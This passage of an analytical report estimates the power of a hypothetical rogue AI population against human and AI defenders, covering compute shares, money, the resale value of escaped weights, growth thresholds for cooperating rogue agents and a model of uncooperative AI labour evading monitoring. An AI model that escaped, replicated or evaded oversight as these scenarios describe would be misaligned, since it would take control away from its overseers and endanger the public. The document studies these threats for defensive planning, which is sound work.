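He assumed an AI system that could do anything a person working remotely could do. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposed that training it would take 10³⁰ operations and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The hardware that trained the system could then run copies for a combined

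10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

or several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware and do research on how to run more copies on it, so Karnofsky treated this as a starting point.

His comparison with the workforce is conservative about working hours. A copy that runs all year works about 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time employee, so 300 million copies at human speed and quality would do the work of nearly 1.3 billion full-time employees.

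Enough chips already exist to run Karnofsky's whole population. At 10¹⁴ operations a second per copy, an H100 at its theoretical top speed could run about 20 copies, so the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run about 400 million. No single company had close to that many chips, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, enough for about 35 million copies.

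The training figure looks less realistic. All of OpenAI's chips, running at top speed for a year, would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁹ operations, a ninth of the 10³⁰ that Karnofsky assumed for one model. If a developer reached human-level AI with 10²⁸ operations, its training hardware could run only 3 million copies for a year. But developers now keep many chips for serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A developer could therefore run millions of copies of a new model without using any of the chips that trained it.

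Karnofsky's example also assumes a single AI system that matches people at more or less every intellectual task. Models have instead become better than people at some tasks while remaining worse at others, so 35 million copies could equal 100 million people at one job and almost none at another.

His argument depends most on the assumption that AI systems across the world work together against humanity, including the ones that people try to use for defence. He considered the objection that many companies and governments will have AI and will keep one another in check, but thought this wouldn't help: "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." In terms of R/D, he counted nearly all AI in R and only people in D.

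A rogue population in this report's sense has only the chips it has obtained. With 10,000 chips, it could run about 200,000 copies, using Karnofsky's estimate of the compute each copy needs. That equals 0.004% of the world's working-age population. His conclusion therefore applies to a world in which the defenders' AI has largely turned against them. It gives much less reason to worry about a small group of escaped copies facing defenders whose AI still works for them.

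Karnofsky also considered a world that keeps human-level AI to a tiny fraction of its computing power. He quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that broke into enough servers could multiply with little competition for the hardware. This is a serious objection to making the world safe by running less AI, because running less would lower D and leave more chips for R. But spare chips were scarce in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that chip rental prices had risen by about 30% that year, so a rogue population would have had to outbid paying customers or steal from them.

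### 10,000 chips against different denominators

Suppose a rogue population has 10,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's computing hardware drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. With the same power use per H100-equivalent, the rogue population would need about 11 megawatts, enough for roughly 9,000 American homes. The hardware would fit in one small datacentre, but it would be harder to find if it were spread among thousands of rented accounts.

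How big this population looks depends almost entirely on what it is compared with:

| Denominator | H100-equivalents | Rogue chips as a percentage of it |
|---|---|---|
| World, sold by end of 2026 (extrapolated) | 50 million | 0.02% |
| World, sold by end of 2025 | 20 million | 0.05% |
| World, running at end of 2025 | 12–16 million | 0.06–0.08% |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 0.6% |
| Colossus 2, the largest datacentre | 1.48 million | 0.7% |
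| OpenAI's research and training, about half its total | 870,000 | 1.1% |
| Cyber defence, if it uses 1% of 16 million running chips | 160,000 | 6% |
| Average country outside the US and China | 19,000 | 53% |
| Cyber defence, if it uses 0.1% of 16 million running chips | 16,000 | 63% |

The percentages differ by a factor of about 3,000, although the rogue population is the same in every row. Uncertainty in the chip data affects the percentages much less. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI, which puts the result between 0.5% and 0.8%.

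The figure for an average country comes from Bogaart and colleagues, who report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Dividing the remaining 18% of 20 million AI chips among roughly 190 countries gives about 19,000 each. A few of these countries have far more, so most have less, and the rogue population would have more AI chips than there are in many countries.

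The two figures for cyber defence are assumptions. Epoch AI estimates who uses the chips and, in OpenAI's case, how much goes to research, but it doesn't separate security work from other uses. A figure based on data would be useful because the result is very sensitive to this number.

A rogue population's share of compute also depends on the date. OpenAI used about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million a year after that. The same 10,000 chips would have equalled 9.7% of that total in 2023, 2.6% in 2024 and 0.6% in 2025. The population would have had to grow about 17-fold over those two years to keep the same share.

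### Adding the people

Chips leave out the people who work on cyber defence. Let a be the number of human-equivalents that one chip provides at this work, R_c and D_c the chips on each side, and P the number of human defenders. If both sides get the same work from each chip,

R / D = a·R_c / (P + a·D_c)

P is 5 million here, a round assumption. The middle row below keeps the earlier assumptions that a chip runs 20 agents and that they work around the clock at human speed with a quality of 0.25. This gives a = 20 × 4.2 × 0.25 = 21. The top row uses 2 agents per chip and a quality of 0.05, and the bottom row uses 20 agents at five times human speed with a quality of 0.5.

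| Human-equivalents per chip | Rogue labour | R/D if defence has 16,000 chips | R/D if defence has 160,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4,200 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 21 | 210,000 | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| 210 | 2.1 million | 25% | 5.4% |

When AI is weak, human staff do nearly all of the defending and the number of chips barely matters. As AI improves, human staff account for less of the defenders' total power, and the ratio of the rogue population's power to the defenders' approaches the ratio of their chips, which is 63% in one case and 6% in the other. A rogue population could therefore become a much bigger threat to defenders who rely on people, even without gaining any chips, just because AI had improved. Defenders can avoid most of that increase by using more AI for defence as it improves.

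AI progress that is available to both sides leaves the balance of power unchanged only if both sides use AI to the same extent. A rogue population consists of AI, so it benefits fully from every improvement, while a water company with one security engineer and no AI does not benefit.

If D counts only the defenders' security work, R should count only the rogue population's attacks. Most instances in the scenario work on earning money. A population that spent 70% of its computing power this way would have 3,000 chips left for everything else. But it could briefly switch the other 7,000 to an attack, and defenders would be unwise to assume it wouldn't. The next section covers what money adds to the population's power.

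### Which denominator fits which threat

When a cyberattack is over in hours, only the people and AI systems already protecting the target can help, so the rest of the world's chips make no difference. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 per browser version. Almost any rogue population could afford that. It is more useful to compare how fast its agents can build an attack with how fast the developer can get the update to users.

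A campaign that lasts for months gives defenders time to bring in more resources, so the denominator should be the resources they could redirect. If governments and companies moved a tenth of the 16 million running chips to defence, they would have 1.6 million, and the rogue population's 10,000 would be 0.6% of that instead of 63%. This would be expensive, because moving a chip to defence generally means taking it from a paying customer when, as Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. Companies might delay until the damage was obvious, and how quickly they agreed to move chips could largely determine whether the campaign remained a nuisance or became a catastrophe.

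In a race to improve AI, a rogue population's computing power is best compared with what the leading developer uses for research. The world total is too large a base for comparison. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025, and much of the rest ran tasks that do nothing to improve frontier models, such as choosing what people see on social media. Ten thousand chips is about 1.1% of the number OpenAI uses for research and training. If the population had the same models and methods as OpenAI and gained no efficiency from being small, it would progress at about 1.1% of the company's pace.

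If the rogue copies are inside a developer, their power may be better measured against the chips that run its monitoring systems and the staff who read the alerts and have the authority to shut things down. Even the company's total compute can mislead as a denominator, because most of its chips are training models and answering customers. A few hundred unmonitored agents could outnumber the monitoring systems and staff.

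None of these denominators helps much in judging the threat from biological weapons. A few dozen agents might supply all the advice a plot could use, and more chips would then add little. The physical limits and defences described earlier matter far more, so a population's share of world compute could fall a hundredfold without reducing the threat much.

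## Wealth and combined measures of power

Money can buy computing power or hire skilled people, so a rogue population's wealth measures what it could get next, which a count of its current computing power or skilled people would miss. Money can also pay people to do physical work that AI systems can't do. Assuming round prices of $3 an hour for each H100-equivalent and $100,000 a year for each person, $1 billion would rent about 38,000 H100-equivalents or employ 10,000 people for a year.

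Conversions like these only work for amounts too small to move the market, so money is a good unit only for a small rogue population. At the same price, renting all 50 million of the world's H100-equivalents for a year would cost about $1.3 trillion, or only a quarter of 1% of the world's personal wealth. But nobody could rent them all, because the price would rise sharply long before the buyer reached the last chip, and many owners wouldn't rent theirs out at all.

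### What $1 billion amounts to

Wealth is the value of what somebody owns on a given date, while income is how much they receive per year. Renting 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $260 million a year at the price above. A rogue population with $1 billion and no income could rent them for nearly four years, while one with no savings but an income of $260 million a year could rent them indefinitely.

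UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) puts personal wealth in 56 markets at about $518 trillion at the end of 2025, and estimates that these markets hold over 92% of the world's total. World output should reach $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses International Monetary Fund projections. The other two amounts in the table are assumptions. The training run uses 100,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at $3 an hour each.

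| Yardstick | Amount | $1 billion as a percentage of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal wealth, end of 2025 | $518 trillion | 0.0002% |
| World output, 2026 | $123.6 trillion | 0.0008% |
| A year's spending on cyber defence (assumed) | $250 billion | 0.4% |
| One frontier training run (assumed) | $720 million | 139% |

World wealth is the least useful of these measures. Much of it is in homes and pensions, which people couldn't sell quickly to pay for defence, and the total excludes what governments own. The United States and Greater China hold more than half of the total, so how much the defenders could raise would depend heavily on what a few governments did.

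UBS also counts 3,302 people with at least $1 billion, 19 of whom have more than $100 billion. People don't generally consider someone a danger to civilisation just for having $1 billion, and a rogue AI population with the same amount would have far more trouble spending it.

Even the trend in a population's share of wealth can mislead. Global personal wealth rose by 10.8% in dollars during 2025, partly because the dollar fell, which raised the dollar value of assets outside America. A population whose wealth stayed at $1 billion all year would have lost about a tenth of its share of world wealth without losing any money.

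### Money that a rogue population can't spend

Banks can freeze accounts, and suppliers can turn away customers they can't identify. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article, proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as companies already can. Without such rights, an AI system has to rely on people to hold its money. Any of them might report the arrangement or keep the money, and the AI system couldn't go to court to get it back.

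Suppose a rogue population has $1 billion, defenders freeze 40% of it, and go-betweens keep a quarter of the rest. It can then spend $450 million. Defenders can therefore reduce R, the rogue population's power, without finding any of the machines it runs on.

Granting the rights would let an AI system spend more of its money, but the article argues that it would also make people safer, because peaceful trade would be worth far more than conflict to both humans and AI systems, and an AI system with property would have something to lose. It isn't clear how far this would apply to a rogue population, which might have aims that trade couldn't satisfy.

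### Whether a model's weights are worth a fortune

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, argue that a rogue AI would have a very valuable asset, its own weights, from the moment it escaped. Mark Xu wrote the post from interviews with Carl Shulman. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can.

In Xu and Shulman's example, a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion to create Alice, an AGI, and Alice copies itself onto the internet. In the usual version of this story, Alice then outgrows Alpha because Alice avoids the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making sure an AI does what its owners want. Xu and Shulman doubt this, since Alpha would start with 100 to 1,000,000 times as many resources as Alice.

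Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. Even if the employee's money doubled every year relative to the fund's, catching up would take 13 years. With more ordinary returns of 10% for the employee and 5% for the fund, which one reader suggested, it would take nearly 200. But if the employee also knows the fund's secret trading strategies, Xu and Shulman suggest that this knowledge could be worth closer to 10% of the fund than 0.01%. Alice likewise has a complete copy of its own weights, which are a large part of what makes Alpha valuable.

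Alice could sell that copy to Beta, a rival that wants to enter Alpha's market. Their estimate of the price amounts to

V = M × k × s

V is what the weights are worth to Beta, M is what a monopoly on the model would be worth, k is the fraction of the profits that survives competition between the two companies, and s is Beta's share of the market. Xu and Shulman take M as one to three times the training cost, k as 0.5 and s as 10–50%. The lowest value of V is $1 trillion × 0.5 × 0.1 = $50 billion, and the highest is $3 trillion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $750 billion. They give the upper figure as $1.5 trillion, but that would require Beta to take the whole market.

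The argument becomes more dramatic as AI becomes more important. If investors expect AGI to produce most of the world's output, they will spend enormous sums on it, and the market for models like Alice will be a moderate fraction of the world's wealth. Xu and Shulman quote Paul Christiano's reasoning that anyone who can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it. This competition would push up chip prices and researchers' pay until a powerful model was worth perhaps three times its training cost, but not 30 times.

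If they are right, a rogue AI on a single server could have a substantial share of the world's wealth but almost none of the world's chips. That would be a serious problem for measuring R in chips. But the AI's wealth would depend on finding a buyer.

#### Who could buy

Xu and Shulman note that a company openly using stolen weights would risk lawsuits and the loss of its customers, and that people would distrust a rogue AI. They suggest that the best buyer might be in another country, beyond the reach of Alpha's lawyers, or might have robots or chip factories that make the model worth more to it than to Alpha. A government that couldn't get the technology legally would be an obvious candidate.

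Any buyer would also be installing the seller on its own computers, and a copy that had already escaped from one owner might work against the next. Whether Alice sent the file first or Beta paid first, the one who went first might get nothing in return. Alice could avoid some of these problems by selling its work instead of its weights, but it would then need chips to run on.

#### What competition does to the price

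Xu and Shulman assume that a second seller would halve the total profits. Ben Pace replied to their post that two companies can often cut profits much further by undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu answered that he was unsure how this would work in practice and hadn't found data. If only 5% of the profits remained, the weights would be worth $5 billion to $75 billion to Beta instead of $50 billion to $750 billion.

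Escaped copies of Alice might also compete with each other, since each has the same file to sell and any buyer could resell it. Unless the copies agreed on a price and kept to it, the file could soon be very cheap.

#### What an older model is worth

The weights are worth most while nobody can get an equally good model for free. Open-weight models were about three months behind the best public ones at the start of December 2026. Suppose a stolen model would earn its buyer $12 billion a year in profit until an equally good open-weight model appeared. With a three-month lead, it would earn $3 billion. If it took two months to agree on a price and get the model running, only $1 billion would be left. A model its developer had never released might have a longer lead and be worth much more.

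If a rogue population runs on an open-weight model, its weights have no market value, because anyone can download them. It can still sell its work, but competition from everyone else who runs that model will push the price towards the cost of computing. A population that paid for its chips would make little profit unless it was unusually good at something or did work that lawful providers refuse to do.

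So Xu and Shulman's argument applies mainly to a new frontier model that has just escaped. Even then, the price of the weights doesn't equal the seller's power. Alice gets money, much of which it may not be able to spend, and the buyer, Beta, becomes stronger and might use its copy against Alice.

Some readers objected to comparing resources at all. Donald Hobson replied that Alpha might officially control resources that actually benefited somebody else. Daniel Kokotajlo added that the copy of Alice still working for Alpha could refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine its plans, and that perhaps no amount of money could fix this. In that case, Alpha's trillion dollars would be worth much less than it seemed.

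### Adding everything up

Political scientists have a long history of trying to combine a country's resources into one number. The best-known result is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* provides for every year from 1816 to 2022. It uses six indicators: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. Each country's figure becomes a share of the world total, and the index is the average of the six shares:

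CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

A rogue population would score very low because it has no citizens, cities, steelworks or soldiers, so nearly all its score would come from energy. Even if it used a tenth of the world's energy, its score would be only a sixth of 10%, or about 1.7%.

The index is also sensitive to single data errors. An earlier version listed Russia's military personnel in 2000 as 15.2 million instead of 1.004 million. Correcting that one typing error, among about 72,000 values, lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

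An index for rogue populations could use different indicators, such as shares of compute, money, skilled labour and access to critical systems. It would still need a rule for combining them. In this invented example, one population has a little of everything, and the other is running inside a leading AI developer:

| | Scattered population | Population inside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1% | 0.01% |
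| Money | 1% | 0.01% |
| Skilled labour | 1% | 0.01% |
| Access | 1% | 3.97% |
| Ordinary average | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean | 1% | 0.045% |

The two populations are equally powerful by the ordinary average of their four shares. The scattered population is 22 times as powerful by the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the shares. The geometric mean suits a plan that needs all four resources at once. But if access alone is enough, the population inside the developer is more dangerous, and neither average reflects that.

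Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, argues that no choice of weights can solve this problem for countries. A country can't easily turn one kind of resource into another, and different kinds have different effects, so any single total depends on arbitrary decisions about what to count. The data can be arbitrary too. In 2014 Nigeria changed how it calculated its economic output, which raised the figure by 89%, though nobody thought the country's power had almost doubled.

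Measuring power in money partly avoids this objection, because market prices are exchange rates between chips, labour and everything else for sale. Unlike a lawful company, though, a rogue population often can't trade at those prices, because many sellers won't deal with it and some of what it would most want, such as control of a developer's servers, isn't for sale.

Kitchen recommends judging power separately for each kind of competition and asking whether rank, the size of the gap or distance from the frontier decides who has the advantage. For a rogue population, distance from the frontier probably matters most in AI research and may hardly matter in hiding from the authorities.

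### Gross and net power

The political scientist Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), criticizes indexes such as CINC for a different reason, which is that they measure gross resources without subtracting what a country has to spend on producing its wealth, looking after its people and keeping order. A large, poor country may have a huge economy and army but need most of both to feed and police its population. China lost the First Opium War to Britain even though it had the bigger economy.

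Beckley's rough measure of net power is total output multiplied by output per person:

power = Y × (Y / N)

Y is output and N is population. Suppose one country has a billion people who each produce $2,000 a year, and another has 50 million people who each produce $20,000. The larger country's output is $2 trillion and the smaller one's is $1 trillion. But on Beckley's measure the smaller country is five times as powerful, because much less of its output goes to necessities.

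Beckley tested the measure on disputes and wars involving great powers over the past 200 years and found that it predicted the outcomes more accurately than gross measures did. When he used it in recent studies from leading journals, most of their statistical models fitted the data better. This is good evidence for subtracting costs, but it comes only from conflicts between states, which have territory to defend and people to feed.

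Predicting who wins is also not quite the same as measuring power. As Kitchen points out, the United States failed to achieve its goals in Vietnam, but few people would say it was less powerful than North Vietnam. Similarly, if a rogue population survived for years, that wouldn't show it was more powerful than the defenders, because they might not have tried very hard to remove it.

Beckley's formula shouldn't be applied directly to AI systems. If a rogue population split the same chips among twice as many copies, each half as productive, its total output would stay the same but its score would halve. People need food and shelter even when they produce nothing, but an idle copy can be stored as a file on a disk. Subtracting a population's costs directly from its output makes more sense.

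Suppose a rogue population earns $1 billion a year. It spends $500 million on computing for the copies that earn the money, and $200 million on hiding, keeping spare copies and replacing machines that defenders shut down. That leaves $300 million for anything else, including attacks or growth. The defenders' gross income is all of world output, but they spend most of it on food, housing, health care and other things people want.

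| Comparison | Rogue population | Defenders | R / D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross income | $1 billion | $123.6 trillion | 0.0008% |
| Money available for the conflict | $300 million | $250 billion | 0.12% |
| The same, if defenders commit 5% of world output | $300 million | $6.2 trillion | 0.005% |

Subtracting both sides' other commitments makes the rogue population look about 150 times as powerful as the gross figures do, and shows how much the defenders hold in reserve. The 0.12% ratio may still be too low, because much of the $250 billion is already spent on stopping ordinary criminals. If only a tenth were free to use against the rogue population, the ratio would be 1.2%. That would be too pessimistic, though, because a software patch that keeps out criminals also keeps out a rogue AI.

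The net figure also depends on what defenders do. If they shut down machines more often and raised the population's cost of hiding from $200 million to $500 million, the population would have nothing left to spend on attacks. Its income would still be $1 billion, so tracking income alone would not reveal the change.

### Cybercrime as a reference point

Societies already live with many hostile people who steal money through computers. Sourbut estimates that cybercrime and malicious software do trillions of dollars of damage a year, but considers this largely manageable. Each $1 trillion is about 0.8% of world output.

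Cybercriminals earn less than the damage they cause. A hospital that loses its computer systems for a week pays for repairs and cancelled operations, and none of that money goes to the attacker. Suppose cybercriminals earn $1 for every $10 of damage they do. If they do $2 trillion of damage, they earn $200 billion, or 0.16% of world output. At the same ratio, a rogue population that earned $1 billion a year would do $10 billion of damage. That is well above the $1.4 billion line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control, but it would add only 0.5% to the cost of cybercrime.

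This is some reason to think that a rogue population of that size would be a nuisance if all it did was steal. Patching does much to keep cybercrime manageable, and it would also work against a rogue population as long as defenders kept up.

Other limits on cybercrime might not apply to a rogue AI population. Criminals belong to many separate groups, which compete and sometimes betray one another. They also spend much of their income on themselves. Their money is only worth something if banks, shops and the wider economy keep working, so most of them have little use for a catastrophe. Copies of one AI model could have the same aims and put all their earnings into one plan.

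Pooling income would matter a great deal at the scale of all cybercrime. At $3 an hour per chip, $200 billion a year would rent about 7.6 million H100-equivalents, more than four times as many as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Thousands of criminal groups splitting that income can't rent chips on that scale, but a single rogue population with all of it might, if it could find owners willing to rent to it.

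## Tipping points in the size and share of a rogue population

Compute, labour and money measure a population's power at one point in time, but whether a weak population stays weak depends on whether it gains members faster than it loses them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, show how this balance could depend on the number of systems that cooperate, even if no single system improves. The research group EleutherAI has modelled a related danger inside AI development, where human oversight could weaken as AI systems do a growing share of the work.

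### Growth without cooperation

Crawley and Tanaka count a system as a member only if it is running and can help add more members, which matches the definition of a rogue population given earlier. A new member can be a new copy on stolen hardware or an already running AI system that joins. A controller and the helper agents it directs count as one member.

Suppose that each of N members works alone and makes one attempt per round to add others. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ (kappa) members on average. In the same round the population loses a fraction μ (mu) of its members, because somebody shuts them down, their credentials expire or their computing budget runs out. The expected change is

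κqN − μN = N(κq − μ)

so the population grows if

q > μ/κ

The size of the population affects how many members it gains or loses, but not whether it grows. Suppose half of the successful attempts produce a working new member (κ = 0.5), and 10% of members disappear each round (μ = 0.1). The population then grows only if each member's success rate is above 0.1/0.5, or 20%. At a success rate of 15%, a population of 10,000 gains 750 members and loses 1,000 each round. A population of ten shrinks by the same percentage.

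Although the threshold c* = μ/κ concerns only the ability of individual members, it is not absolute, because defenders affect both μ and κ. If they remove copies twice as fast, μ doubles and the success rate each member needs doubles to 40%. If they secure enough machines to halve the number of new members each success brings in, κ halves and the required rate is also 40%.

### Growth with cooperation

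Now suppose all members share one attempt per round. They divide up the work and pool what they learn, and if the attempt succeeds, every member can use the result to add others. If p(N) is the chance that a group of N succeeds, the expected change is N(κp(N) − μ). The population grows if p(N) is above μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. Since p(N) rises with N, a large group can grow where a small group of the same systems would die out.

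To work out how fast p(N) rises, they treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of choices, and make three assumptions:

1. Searching one step deeper multiplies the number of paths to check, so each step costs several times as much work as the one before.
2. Each extra step solves the same fraction of the cases that were still unsolved.
3. The group's useful work is proportional to its number of members.

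Together these give

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N / N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate that testers have measured for a group of N_ref members, and β (beta) is the collaboration gain, which sets how much extra members help. Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to p_crit and solving for N gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

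In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a company has tested groups of up to 16 agents, and the groups of 16 succeeded 10% of the time. Growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035, so each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by only 2.4%. The critical size is

16 × (0.90 / 0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 16 × 28.9 ≈ 463

The table applies their formula to several group sizes, using the values of κ and μ from the invented example above.

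| Members | Chance that the shared attempt succeeds | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −5% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +4.1% |

Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. A company that tested only 16 agents would see the population shrink by 5% a round, and might wrongly conclude that any number of agents would be safe.

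A population of 463 agents would need between 23 and 3,700 H100-equivalents, using the earlier range of 0.05 to 8 per agent. That is less than 0.02% of the world's AI chips, so a population could start to grow by itself while its share of world compute was still negligible.

### How defenders change the critical size

The critical size looks like a fixed number, but it rises steeply as defenders get better at removing copies. This table keeps everything else in the example the same:

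| Members lost per round (μ) | Success rate needed for growth | Critical size |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 15% | 82 |
| 10% | 20% | 463 |
| 12.5% | 25% | 2,900 |
| 15% | 30% | 21,000 |
| 20% | 40% | 1.7 million |
| 50% | 100% | None |

Doubling losses from 10% to 20% raises the critical size about 3,700-fold. In the last row, losses cancel gains even if every attempt succeeds, so no population can grow.

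The effect is this large only because β is so small. If extra members hardly help, a population needs very many of them to make up for slightly higher losses. With a β of 0.3, doubling the losses would raise the critical size only from 24 to 62. Defenders therefore have much less influence over the critical size if the systems cooperate well.

Better AI lowers the critical size. If a new model raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15%, the critical size would fall from 463 to 90. Defenders could bring it back to 463 by raising losses from 10% to about 12.2% per round. Each estimate therefore holds only for one model facing one level of defence, and Crawley and Tanaka recommend re-estimating the critical size for every new generation of models.

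So the critical size is a relative threshold, even though it is a number of AI systems. But it depends on how quickly defenders find and remove copies, which can be only loosely related to their total power, D. A rich country that can't trace rogue agents might remove fewer of them than a small hosting company that checks its customers' identities.

### Constant losses and unlimited resources

In the model, the population loses the same fraction of its members each round whatever its size, but in practice a larger population is easier to notice. Suppose that defenders overlook a population of fewer than 5,000 but double its losses to 20% per round above that size. In the example, it would then need a success rate of 40% to avoid shrinking. Its actual rate would be far lower, so it would shrink until defenders overlooked it again. It could hover around 5,000 for years and remain a nuisance.

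The loss rate could also fall as a population grows. If defenders have the staff to remove only 100 copies per round, they remove 10% of a population of 1,000 but just 1% of a population of 10,000. The bigger population would then have an advantage in both attack and survival. Which effect is stronger depends on whether defenders can expand their response as quickly as the problem grows.

The assumption of unlimited resources is false in the long run. As a population takes over the easiest machines, each success brings in fewer new members and κ falls. If only 100,000 machines were within reach, and κ fell in proportion to the number already taken, the population in the example would level off at about 36,000.

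Crawley and Tanaka also tried other assumptions about cooperation, since groups can duplicate work or waste time on coordination.

| How useful work grows with the population | Critical size in the example |
|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 463 |
| More slowly than its size | 1,714 |
| Levels off in large groups | 550 |
| Falls again in very large groups | 761, but populations above 2,610 shrink |

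If work levels off and β is below about 0.026, no population is large enough to grow. The upper limit in the last row applies only if the population cannot avoid overcrowding by splitting into separate groups or leaving some members idle.

The equations also describe averages, but luck matters a great deal when one shared attempt decides each round. A population of 400 is below the critical size but has about a 20% chance of succeeding and growing to 560. A population of 600 has about an even chance of failing three times in a row and shrinking to 437. The critical size is therefore better read as a range in which the odds change than as an exact threshold.

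The value of β is the weakest part of the example. To see whether their formula was plausible, Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to results that OpenAI had published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, β was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. On difficult web searches, it was between 0.11 and 0.33. The software test alone would put the critical size in the example anywhere from about 1,800 down to 88. Each fit uses only three data points, and neither test measures the ability to add members, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the results as a consistency check. They don't claim that any existing population is near a tipping point.

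### Growth and harm

A population above its critical size may still be unable to cause a catastrophe. The model has no term for what the members want, how much harm each one does, or what they could damage. A population of thousands of agents that hijack chips to earn money might grow for a long time and remain a nuisance. A population below its critical size could still cause a catastrophe before it died out, if it had a suitable weapon and used it.

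The model also has no fixed length for a round, and that length largely determines whether people can react. In the example, a population of 1,000 takes about 47 rounds to double, which is nearly seven weeks if a round lasts a day and about two days if it lasts an hour.

It also holds each member's ability fixed, so the growth comes entirely from numbers. A real population might lower its critical size by switching to a better open-weight model, while defenders might raise it by patching the flaws the population had been using.

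### Uncooperative labour inside AI development

EleutherAI's model divides the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI into two pools, cooperative and uncooperative. Work is uncooperative if thorough later audits would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to pass the same behaviour on to future systems. All other work is cooperative. The labour is divided by task, so a single AI system can contribute to both pools. The model does not include escaped systems.

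The model measures time by the ratio A/H₀, where A is AI labour and H₀ is the human labour that goes into AI development. When the ratio is 1, removing the AI would roughly halve the pace of progress. EleutherAI estimates that the ratio is now about 0.2 and, at its central growth rate, expects it to reach 1 in about a year.

The uncooperative pool starts at 5% of AI labour. Tests and monitoring by AI companies found misbehaviour in roughly 2.5% of cases, and EleutherAI doubles that figure because it assumes these checks miss about half of the misbehaviour.

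Under the central estimates, the uncooperative share then rises. If human labour is negligible and 5 of every 100 units of AI labour are uncooperative, about 6.2% of the work of the 95 cooperative units accidentally produces uncooperative AI, which EleutherAI calls leakage. This adds 5.9 units. The 5 uncooperative units also reproduce themselves, bringing the total to 10.9. Existing fixes catch 28% of these, and the remaining 7.8 units make up about 8% of the next generation. Today humans still do most of the work, so leakage is the main source of uncooperative AI, and reproduction by existing uncooperative AI adds little.

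Uncooperative systems work on evading detection, which lowers the proportion that fixes catch from 28% to about 19%. Their share settles at around 25%, rather than the roughly 16% it would reach if fixes kept catching 28%. It passes 10% when AI labour is about ten times human labour, roughly 1.4 years after parity.

EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, a line it says it chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Crawley and Tanaka's critical size is a tipping point because the same systems grow or die out depending on how many there are at the start. EleutherAI's 10% line isn't a tipping point of this kind, since the rates in its model determine where the share ends up, regardless of where it starts. With slightly worse rates, the uncooperative pool takes over completely.

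Any one of these changes would keep the share below 10%:

| What changes | How much it has to change |
|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative work | About half the central estimate |
| How well uncooperative AI reproduces itself | About 30% less effectively than cooperative AI |
| Investment in monitoring | About 3 times as much |
| Speed of fixing known problems | About 6 times as fast |

Fixing known problems faster has limited value without better monitoring. Even extremely fast repairs would leave the share at about 8%, because problems have to be noticed before they can be fixed.

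The central result is fragile. When EleutherAI varied seven uncertain inputs, the rogue share stayed below 10% in 35% of the simulations. Leakage and self-reproduction mattered most, followed by the contest between evasion and monitoring, and the evidence on all three is poor. EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative AI reproduces itself as well as cooperative AI does, partly on the basis of Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption that each side can copy what works for the other. EleutherAI also counts all of today's misbehaviour as the kind that spreads to later systems, although it accepts that most of it isn't. If only a tenth of it were, the rogue share would end up at about 1.5%.

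Tracking observed misbehaviour over time would help only partly. When it was no higher at parity than today, 60% of the simulations ended below the 10% line, compared with 29% when it was higher. But for every simulation that ended well, there was one that ended badly whose observed record stayed within two percentage points of it, so a clean record could not prove that things were going well.

Much of the uncooperative labour might come from systems that cheat on one task and do the next one honestly, with no common plan, so a 25% share would not mean that a rogue population held a quarter of the world's power. The model is more relevant to the defenders' side of the ratio R/D. If a quarter of the work on new AI systems made them harder to oversee, defenders would have good reason to doubt that those systems would work for them against a rogue population. EleutherAI considers the model unreliable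 once the uncooperative pool is large, because it omits open conflict between the pools and any emergency response by people.

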